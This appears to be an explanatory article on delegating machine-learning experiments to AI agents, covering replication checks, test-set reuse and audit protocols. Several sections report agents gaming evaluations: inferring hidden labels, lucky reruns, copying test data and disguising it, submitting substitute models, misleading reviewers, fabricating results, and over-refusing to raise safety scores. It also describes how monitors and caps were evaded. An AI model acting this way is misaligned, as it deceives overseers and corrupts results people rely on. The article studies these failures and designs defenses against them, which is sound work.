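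A clean run can also be less faithful to the original experiment than the label suggests. GPT-4.1 wrote the printed contract for DPR, a system that finds passages relevant to a question. The contract allows fewer training passes and smaller batches so that the work fits on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory, and the DPR run counts as clean by that reduced standard.

Yu and colleagues also compared ABE-Ralph with other agents, using a score they devised that combines design, reliability, rigour and completeness. Given equivalent instructions, ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 and Claude Code 51.0. The score excludes how closely a run matched the original method, which they rated separately. ABE-Ralph also led on that rating, by 90 to 78.

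They then removed each check in turn. The average score fell by 5.5 points without the semantic check, 1.6 without the structural check and 0.7 without the numerical check. Like the faulty ablations described earlier, this experiment does not isolate the checks, so the drops are not clear evidence for AI review. The appendix describes the removals as changes to the agent's instructions, and some of these changes affected more than the check. For example, the version without the structural check also skipped the search for existing code.

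### Repairing a run that exceeds its memory

Several of the deviations began when something broke and the agent had to find a way to continue. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs out of GPU memory while training on images of 256 by 256 pixels. The agent could finish the run by shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels, but this would change the experiment, because each image would keep only a sixteenth of its pixels and might lose the details the model was supposed to learn from.

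*Gradient accumulation* saves memory without touching the images. Suppose the batch size is 64. For each image, the program calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. It then averages all 64 gradients and updates the weights once:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₆₄) / 64

With accumulation, the program processes 16 images at a time. It keeps the average gradient of each group, written G, and updates the weights only after four groups:

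g = (G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄) / 4

Both formulas give the same g, so the model learns the same way, apart from rounding and any random choices made during training. Simply reducing the batch size to 16 would not be equivalent, because training would update the weights four times as often, using noisier gradients.

Examples need equal weight across groups, which is easy to get wrong with text. If one group has 100 tokens and another has 300, averaging their two averages gives each token in the smaller group three times as much influence. Any cap on the size of the gradient must apply to the combined gradient, not to each group's gradient.

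Accumulation does not work for every method, because some depend on which examples the program processes together. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, rescales values by the mean and variance of the current group. With 16 images instead of 64, the estimate of the mean is twice as noisy, and accumulating gradients does not fix that. Contrastive learning trains a model to pick out the right match from the other examples in the batch. In DPR, some of the wrong matches for a question are the passages that belong to the other questions. A batch of 64 questions supplies 63 of these wrong passages, but a group of 16 supplies only 15, which makes the task easier and can leave the model less well trained. The contract for DPR lists smaller batches as a risk to the scores but permits them.

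For contrastive methods, the agent can often save memory without splitting the batch by recalculating intermediate values instead of storing them, though this takes longer. If that doesn't save enough memory, it should ask for a larger GPU.

### Which repairs an agent may make

The memory example suggests a rule. If a repair leaves the calculation, the data, the amount of training and the scoring unchanged, the agent may make it without asking. It should log the repair and apply it to the baseline wherever the baseline uses the same code. If the agent can't show that the calculation is the same, it must stop and ask.

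The agent can often test this with little compute. For accumulation, it could run the original and repaired code on images small enough to fit in memory and check that the first few weight updates match to within rounding error. Small images are fine here because nobody will report the scores.

| Problem | Repair and log | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Out of memory | Accumulate gradients, if no part of the method depends on the batch | Use smaller images, shorter texts, a smaller model or a smaller batch |
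| Pretrained model won't download | Retry, or use an identical copy | Train from scratch or use another model |
| Software won't install | Build the same version from source | Substitute another version or rewrite it |
| Dataset is missing | Use a copy with the same digital fingerprint | Use a subset, another dataset or synthetic data |
| Run stops early | Resume from the full saved state | Train for fewer steps, use fewer seeds or skip the baseline |

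Salunkhe and colleagues describe both kinds of software repair by the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one run, the model rebuilt a failing package from source. When the original scoring program exceeded the memory limit, the model wrote a replacement and checked it against the original. In another run, it replaced a package with its own version without checking it, and the automated auditor disqualified the result. Under the rule above, the agent would have needed to ask before rewriting the scoring program, even though it checked the replacement well, because an agent should not change how its own work is scored.

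If the person in charge approves a change that alters the experiment, the report should present the result as a test under new conditions. Even when it is labelled honestly, the new experiment may not test the original claim. In a public logbook from *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena set out to check a paper about running language models on long texts. The experiment gave ten maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 30%. It is labelled toy-scale in the logbook, but no maths score from an unrelated model, high or low, is evidence about the paper's method.

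### When the replication fails

When an agent fails to find a published effect, either the claim is false or the attempt was poor. In the summer of 2026, participants in the challenge that produced the maths logbook used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 23% of the papers had at least one claim that the automated judging marked as falsified or contested. But independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so some of those failures probably came from poor attempts rather than false claims. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* also offered the first 750 participants only $20 each in computing credit, which does not buy much training.

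Careful attempts can also give ambiguous results. In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' 400 runs, the agent followed the method but missed the published number by more than the tolerance. The researchers could not tell whether agent errors or differences in seeds and hardware caused these misses, because no person had repeated the experiments on the same computers.

The results in CORE-Bench are known to be reproducible, so when an agent fails to reproduce one, the agent is usually at fault. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with one set of agent software and 95% with another. Someone who saw only the weaker result would have doubted many sound papers. Asking the agent for its confidence would not have helped. In repeated runs of five agents, the average success rate was 93% but the average stated confidence was 32%, and confidence distinguished right answers from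 wrong ones no better than chance.

A simple calculation shows how much the agent's ability matters. Suppose the second team thinks that the first team's claim is 70% likely to be true. Its agent confirms 41% of true claims, and mistakenly confirms 5% of false ones. If the agent fails to confirm this claim, the probability that the claim is true falls only to 59%:

0.7 × 0.59 / (0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.59

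If the agent could confirm 90% of true claims, the same failure would lower the probability that the claim is true to 20%. The second team therefore needs to know how often its agent confirms true claims.

### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a known result that the agent must reproduce before its failures count as evidence. For the second team, the natural choice is the baseline score of 60. If the agent gets 52, something is wrong with the data, the training or the scoring, and there is no point in testing the method yet. Xia and colleagues' system likewise required a working baseline before any ablation.

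The baseline doesn't contain A, B or C, so the agent can recover it and still have built those parts incorrectly. They need smaller controls. If the paper reports that filter A drops 8% of the training documents, the agent can run its own filter and compare the share before it trains anything. The most common error in Salunkhe and colleagues' runs, found in 63 of them, was writing the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part before spending computing time on it. Better agents may simply be more likely both to check and to succeed, but the check takes so little computing time that every protocol for a rebuild should require it.

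To estimate the agent's success rate, the team can have it replicate several published results that other people have confirmed. These should be about as difficult as the real task and need the same skills, because an agent that can rerun code may still be poor at rebuilding a method. The agent also shouldn't be able to look up the answers. In nine of Salunkhe and colleagues' runs, the agent reported a number that came with the released files. Kim and colleagues removed the results from the papers in their study to prevent this, but a model may still remember a famous result.

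A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate. An agent that recovers nine out of ten results could have a true success rate from about 60% to 98%. The team should also include a few claims it knows to be false, since agents also report success too readily. Salunkhe and colleagues' agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 73.

The team should decide in advance what each outcome will mean. If the agent fails to reproduce the control results, the replication is inconclusive, whatever score the method gets. If it reproduces them but finds no gain across ten seeds, the claim is doubtful, and rerunning the published code can help narrow down the reason. If the published code still gives 66 while the rebuilt version gives 60, the difference probably comes from something in the code that the paper does not describe, or from a mistake in a part that the controls did not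 cover. The agent can look for the cause by putting the original parts into the rebuilt version one at a time until the score changes.

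## Keeping the evaluation independent of the agent

The team's protocol keeps the test set away from the agent. If the agent could check test scores during the search, it could drop settings that help only on the validation prompts, but it would then be using the test set as a second validation set. By the end, the team would have no untouched data on which to judge the winner.

Fresh seeds remove only the part of the winner's curse that comes from lucky training runs. If the agent has settled on a configuration that happens to suit the test prompts, runs with new seeds will be scored on the same prompts and show the same advantage. The team would need new prompts to find out that the advantage is not real.

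### How quickly a test set wears out

A test set lasts much longer if nobody uses its scores to choose the next model. Suppose the team fixes *k* models in advance and scores them all on *n* test items. Each score is an average over *n* items, so a large error is unlikely. As Blum and Hardt explain in *The Ladder* (2015), the chance that at least one of the *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most

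2k · e^(−2ε²n)

Doubling *k* doubles this bound, but a slightly larger ε offsets the increase. The largest error among the *k* scores is therefore of order √(log k / n), which grows very slowly as the team scores more models.

The formula no longer applies when earlier scores influence the choice of later models. Blum and Hardt show how large the error can become with an attack that is essentially as follows. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test with *n* yes-or-no questions, hands in *k* sheets of random answers, and learns the score of each. About half of the sheets score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet is slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote combines these advantages into a larger one. The final sheet's score exceeds 50% by order √(k / n), but on new questions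 it would be right only half the time.

For a test of 10,000 questions, the false gains work out at roughly these numbers of percentage points:

| Random sheets scored | Report the best sheet | Vote among the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 21 |

Scoring ten times as many sheets adds about 0.3 points in the first case but roughly triples the false gain in the second.

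People seldom overfit this badly. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The public leaderboard scored 1,785 submissions from 200 teams on 3,600 test items. The top 50 submissions did no better on those items than on the 8,400 the organisers had held back. A contestant who only checks whether a new attempt clearly beats the previous best learns too little to overfit much. Hu and Tang give a similar explanation for why greedy agent loops do less damage than expected. An agent that submits thousands of times and studies every small change in the score could come much closer to the worst case.

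### Giving the agent less to learn from

Two mechanisms from 2015 make a test set last longer by restricting what each reply reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a *reusable holdout*. In the team's case, the agent could submit a model and its validation score, say 66, to a program that the agent cannot read. The program calculates the test score and compares the two. If they are within a threshold, say 4 points, the program only confirms the validation score. If the gap is larger, it returns the test score and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections. The program adds a little random noise to the threshold and to each correction, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

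An agent whose scores hold up learns almost nothing about the test prompts. When a score does not hold up, the noise limits what the agent can learn, because replacing any single prompt would barely change how likely the replies are. This property, called *differential privacy*, prevents the agent from tuning its models to individual prompts. The number of questions can then grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of corrections grows no faster than about *n*².

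Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. With an ordinary holdout, an analyst who used both sets to pick the 500 most promising attributes measured an accuracy of over 63%. The reusable holdout prevented this overfitting, although its accuracy estimates could still be off by up to the 4-point threshold.

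The formal guarantee is of little use for a small benchmark. If the proof's constants are taken literally, a benchmark would need more than five million test items to keep 100 replies within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's values for direct use, and they used looser settings in their own experiment.

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* mechanism, designed for leaderboards, reveals a new score only when a submission beats the best so far by a set margin. If the margin is 1 point and the best score is 64, a model that scores 64.6 gets the reply 64. A model that scores 65.3 gets the reply 65, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. A percentage can rise by a full point at most 100 times, which limits the number of informative replies however many models the agent submits. For *k* submissions and *n* test examples,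 the worst-case error is of order (log k / n)^(1/3), up to minor factors, so it grows with the logarithm of *k* rather than its square root. However, an agent whose submission fails cannot tell whether it came close.

A second version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new model and the best one so far. Blum and Hardt attacked it with the voting trick on 4,000 hidden labels. The Ladder's reported score stayed within the range expected from chance, while Kaggle's usual leaderboard became heavily biased. On the real photo submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle.

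Parallel agents weaken this protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a Ladder needs about *M* times as many test items if one contestant holds *M* accounts. Nine agents that share their scores are much like one contestant with nine accounts. The simplest remedy is to run a single Ladder for the whole group.

Both mechanisms restrict only what the agent can learn from scores. They do not help if the agent can open the test file or if the test items contain a shortcut to the right answer.

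### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

Two Anthropic studies show what can happen when agents search hard for a better score. In both, the agents invented the training methods and ran the experiments. This delegates more than a sweep does and gives agents more ways to game the evaluation.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chat replies. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

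(s − w) / (c − w)

Here *w* is the teacher's score, *c* is the student's score after training on correct labels, and *s* is its score under the method being tested. If the teacher gets 60% and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%, a method that reaches 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of total work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared findings and code. Giving each agent a different, loosely described starting direction led to faster progress and a higher final score than letting them choose their own, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas.

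This is strong evidence that agents can make fast progress on a measurable problem, but the comparison with humans is uneven. The human researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is the best score found in a long search rather than a measurement on untouched data.

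The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' machines and tried to clear the data of patterns that revealed the answers. The agents still gamed the evaluation in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They found patterns in the maths and coding data that pointed to the right answer without the weak teacher's help. They tried many seeds, kept the model that scored best by luck and used it to train the next one. They worked out some of the hidden test labels from the scores the server returned. On coding problems, they tested the candidate programs to see which worked, which gave them correct labels but bypassed the research question. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game the evaluation.

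Limiting submissions did not help much. A cap of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed the gaming, but under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the gaming returned. The theory suggests one reason, which is that if the worst-case error grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions, cutting submissions by 90% removes only about two thirds of that error. A cap also does nothing about shortcuts in the data, which an agent can find without submitting anything. A Ladder would have made labels harder to infer, because it hides small changes in the score, but it would still have rewarded a method that used a shortcut.

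On maths and coding, testing on questions from outside the training distribution did not expose the shortcuts either, because methods that relied on shortcuts also did well on those questions. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat data, where shortcuts were harder to find, and kept maths and coding for checking whether the finished methods also worked there.

That check gave mixed results. The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on maths and code, changing only the hyperparameters. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers also used the company's own training system to test a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The method had previously recovered 0.78 of the gap, but here it gained 0.5 points, which was within the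 noise. They suspect that they did not get good enough judgements from the production model, and they tried only one simple way of getting them. This trial gives no evidence that such methods work at scale, though one trial is not enough to show that they fail.

The study also supports leaving the agent's working method open. During development, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which the agents proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained fully and analysed the results. The agents did worse with this workflow than without one, because they rushed untested ideas into full training runs. When free to choose, they first designed a small experiment to test the idea's premise. This evidence comes from development logs rather than a controlled comparison, and it concerns agents that invent methods. It does not justify leaving the seeds or the scoring open,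 since one way the agents inflated their scores was by using their freedom over seeds.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a stricter environment. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

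The agents in the April study submitted predictions for test items they could see. In August, they submitted a trained model instead. A separate evaluator ran the tests under a user account whose files the agents could not read, and it returned only summary scores. The agents knew which benchmarks counted toward the score but never saw the test items. Each failure also had a hidden benchmark that did not affect the score.

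Between three and five benchmarks counted towards the score for each failure. For each one, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method with shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.36. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero. An agent therefore gains little by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

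In separate runs, a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The team's best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −12% and 2% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three larger teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark and improved the score on it, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not worked on was close to zero.

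Before training, the agent had to write a short paper that described its method and contained no results. The system froze this text and reused it after scoring, so the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. The idea comes from preregistration, although the paper fixes the method rather than a prediction. An AI monitor then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved.

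### Lucky reruns

The ten teams proposed 1,601 methods. After the runs, another AI monitor searched the full record of the agents' work, including their stated reasoning, and flagged 39 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted something unchanged to try for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three of its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

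The true number may be higher, because 39 includes only what a Claude model noticed in other Claude models' work. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The reruns, at least, are easy to prevent. The evaluator could score each method only once, as Jain and Linares's system did, or return the average of all the method's scores.

### How well the methods held up

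On the hidden benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also retrained one leading method per failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to retrain, so the benchmarks were no longer fully independent for this test.

The cleanest evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool that played no part in selecting methods in the main experiments. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the worst response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, but much of the search seems to have added little. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt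 injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-leaderboard method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. This comparison covered only two failures, with four methods for each, but it fits a familiar pattern in which later gains are increasingly specific to the benchmarks.

Two week-long runs, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, used the Petri audit as the score. The easiest way to look safe in such an audit is to refuse more requests, so the evaluator rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without this check, the agents would have reported a score more than twice as high for a model that was less helpful.

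Even the accepted winner was exactly at the limit for refusals, and the winner on the larger model passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When agents make hundreds of attempts, some will narrowly pass any given check, and those that sacrifice the most helpfulness will tend to score highest. The team should therefore set the margin in such a check at a loss it would actually accept.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. The 65% score comes from the same kind of audit that guided the search, so it is less trustworthy than the results on hidden benchmarks.

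### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers, however, never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so selection also inflates it. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The result supports the narrower claim that an agent with feedback can quickly overtake an expert's first attempt. That may still be useful, since model fees were about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

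Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either. The final scores were similar in the 30 runs with such an idea and the 30 without. The agents in both groups had read a survey of the published literature, so the result does not show that they could do without human ideas altogether.

### Harness ablations with one run each

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the agents' working environment, using sycophancy as the test case. These are the best scores after 150 methods, as a percentage of the possible improvement:

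| Environment | Best score |
|---|---|
| Everything available | 23.3 |
| No shared forum | 17.1 |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7 |
| No internet, but a stored literature survey | 29.4 |

Each row in the table is a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs differ by more than the gaps in the table. The apparent six-point gain from the forum could therefore be noise, as could the apparent six-point gain from removing the internet while keeping a survey. Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it isn't enough to decide which parts to keep.

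Restricting the training methods made a larger difference. When the agents could use only standard fine-tuning on example answers, the best score over a full run was 4.5% or 6.0%, depending on the data allowed. Adding one technique that keeps the model close to its original version raised the best score to 18.7%, and with no restriction it was 26.4%. These were also single runs, but the differences are several times larger.

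### A capability check that can miss a 12-point drop

A safer model is not much use if it has become worse at other tasks, so each method in the main experiments had to pass a check on three standard tests: 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. The evaluator rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's.

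That rule is lenient. With 200 prompts and a score of 70%, the interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so two such intervals overlap unless the scores differ by nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. They say it rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

With the winning methods, instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them, and every method still passed. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, because several failures share a model and all share the same prompts, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. General knowledge held up on eight of the ten. The abstract's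 phrase "largely preserving general capability" is fair for knowledge but too generous for instruction-following.

The same 200 prompts could have supported a much more sensitive check, because both models answer them and the evaluator can compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the trained model fails 30 prompts that the original passed, and passes 10 that the original failed. The drop is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.1, which is clearly significant, but the original rule would have allowed it.

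A stricter rule would require evidence that a method's loss is small, rather than accept any method not shown to have a large loss. To show that a method loses no more than 3 points when its true loss is zero, the team would need about 850 prompts, assuming the models disagree on a fifth of them. The stricter rule matters most after a long search, because a lenient check lets the agents improve the safety score with methods whose losses go undetected.

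### How often agents cheat with fewer safeguards

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to raise a base model's score on a chosen benchmark. A base model can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. The agent had internet access and a copy of the evaluation script. The rules forbade training on test data, changing the evaluation or submitting a different model. An AI judge checked each run for violations, and a flagged run received the base model's original score.

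Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, at 23.2%, and also the most violations. The judge flagged 12 of its 84 runs (14%), eight of them on one coding benchmark. In this round of auditing, the judge raised 23 flags against five agents and none against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the second-highest score. That makes the evidence weak for the link Rank and colleagues see between capability and rule-breaking.

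Some violations were plainly deliberate. Agents copied test questions into their training data, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed functions to disguise the copies. After several training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model and admitted it in a code comment. Other violations look more like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test data of a benchmark whose public files are labeled "train". In another run, the same model noted that it could use an access key only for evaluation. More than four hours later, it used the key to generate training data, probably because the rule was no longer in its working memory.

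An agent that has acknowledged a rule may still break it late in a long run. Keeping the key and the test data out of its reach is safer and also prevents honest mistakes.

The fall from 14% to the 2.4% in Chen and colleagues' study does not show that newer agents cheat less, because the two studies used different models, judges and definitions. Two thirds of the cases in the later study were reruns, which are not among the violations Rank and colleagues describe. Prior review of the code may also have discouraged some attempts. Scores on the benchmark have since risen, but a score alone is not enough to tell whether the agent followed the rules. On one of its four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own assistant version.

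### Which safeguards stopped what

| Safeguard | What it stopped | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Most agents avoided test data in most runs | 12 of 84 runs by the highest-scoring agent |
| Cap on submissions | Gaming, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours | The same gaming, at any practical cap |
| Hidden labels | Agents could not simply read the answers | Agents inferred some labels from scores |
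| Model submitted instead of predictions | No leak of test answers reported | Lucky reruns |
| Several benchmarks, geometric mean | Methods that improved only one benchmark | Methods that made the model refuse more |
| Limit on refusals | Most of the highest-scoring unhelpful models | Winners right at the limit |
| Capability check | Collapses in ability | Drops of up to 11 to 13 points |
| Code review before training | Forbidden methods it recognised | Unknown |

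The evidence behind these rows varies. Wen and colleagues tried several submission caps. Chen and colleagues ran teams with a single benchmark and also scored the models that the refusal limit rejected. Nobody ran the August environment without its code monitor, so we don't know how many attempts the monitor prevented. The rows on submissions compare different models and tasks.

The team's sweep needs only some of these measures. Its 40 configurations are fixed, so a Ladder would add little. The agent should hand over trained models and have no access to the test prompts or the scoring program. The team should score each finalist once per seed. On tests of general ability, it should compare the method with the baseline on each prompt. If the sweep later becomes an open-ended search, the team should also set aside a benchmark from a different source before the search starts and not use it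 until the agent has submitted its final method.

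## Checking the work from logs and reruns

The agent hands over its 20 final models and a report. The team scores the models itself, and the method leads the baseline by 66 to 60. The agent had no way to alter those scores, but they don't reveal how it trained the models. The method's runs may have lasted longer than the baseline's, or used different documents, without a word about it in the report. An audit can find this out in five steps:

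1. Compare the code that ran with the code attached to the protocol. Every changed line should be a permitted repair or a logged deviation. Check the settings and the number of training examples that each run recorded when it started, because a command can override the settings file.
2. Account for every launched run. The job scheduler's own records should show the 100 planned runs, their permitted retries and nothing else. An eleventh final seed suggests that the agent replaced a low score.
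3. Recompute the reported numbers from the raw outputs with a script that the agent did not write.
4. Rerun a random sample of the sweep on fresh seeds, from a clean copy of the code. With seed noise of 1 point, a rerun typically differs from the original by about 1.4 points, so a single gap of 2 points means little. Over ten reruns, the average gap should be within about 0.9 points of zero.
5. Have a person read the runs that carry the conclusion. Here, these are the winning sweep run on each side and the final runs.

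Rerunning the code exposes scores that it does not produce. But a rerun repeats any fault in the code, so the team also has to compare the code and read the logs.

### Four pitfalls in two AI-scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much a finished paper can hide. They examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out and write up whole studies. They invented a task so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, to be accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

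In the test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. The names were random and the order changed with every run, but the list showed the best score so far for each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. Removing the scores barely changed this. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices about evenly over five levels of difficulty when it saw no scores, but 47% were at the easiest level when it did.

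To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no such use. They did find that the systems sometimes used only part of the data, or generated their own, without disclosing it in their papers. Five runs of The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit this way, and three of those scored 100%. Agent Laboratory also generated a dataset in one run, but that run scored 66%, below the 70% limit, so the problem could not be detected from the score.

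In the test of metric misuse, the systems had two equally valid measures to choose from, one giving more weight to examples with many shapes and the other to those with many colours. Errors planted in the test labels lowered one measure more than the other. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. It reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where that came first, including the ten where it was lower. It reported both measures in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as training loss.

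The last test checked whether test scores influenced which experiment each system selected. Each system's selection step received five finished experiments, ranked by their training and validation scores. In one version, the test scores followed the same ranking. In the other, Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, which should not have affected the choice. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment in 78.5% of 200 trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82% to 31.5%, while its rate of choosing the bottom-ranked experiment, which now had the best test score, rose from zero to 49%. This is the clearest of the four results because only the test scores differed between the two versions.

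Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each pitfall, half of them faulty. It judged them once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well:

| Pitfall | Faults found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
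| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Overall, the auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with everything. The gain is convincing, though Luo and colleagues planted some of the leakage and metric faults by hand, and an agent's own faults may be harder to spot. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice. If one project in ten were faulty instead of half, more than three quarters of the better-informed auditor's alarms would be false.

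### What a fixed protocol removes

The team's protocol fixes the prompts and the measure, so the agent doesn't choose the benchmark or metric. The agent also never sees the test scores, so it can't use them for selection.

An agent can still change the data without disclosing it, even if a rule forbids this. It can load a tenth of the documents to save time, and the code will run as before. Several of the replications by Yu and colleagues went wrong this way. The agent can also run a configuration twice and keep the higher validation score. If it calculates validation scores with its own script, it can replace the measure, as The AI Scientist v2 did. The audit should therefore concentrate on the data each run loaded, the number of runs and the scoring script.

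### Fabricated results and misplaced numbers

An agent may also report experiments that never ran. The most quoted figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 machine-learning research tasks. The paper's abstract says that coding agents often produce fabricated or invalid results, "e.g., in 80% of the cases". Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, produced such results in eight of ten tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could have been anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the result is weak evidence about current models.

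The agent typically made up data after its code crashed or a dependency failed, even when its instructions forbade this. Human reviewers, who mainly read the papers, noticed implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should score about 0.5. An AI judge that also had the code and logs found more cases. *YouRA* (2026) later looked for the same kinds of failure in three research systems running on matched models. The agent from MLR-Bench did significantly worse than the other two, so the software around a model evidently matters too.

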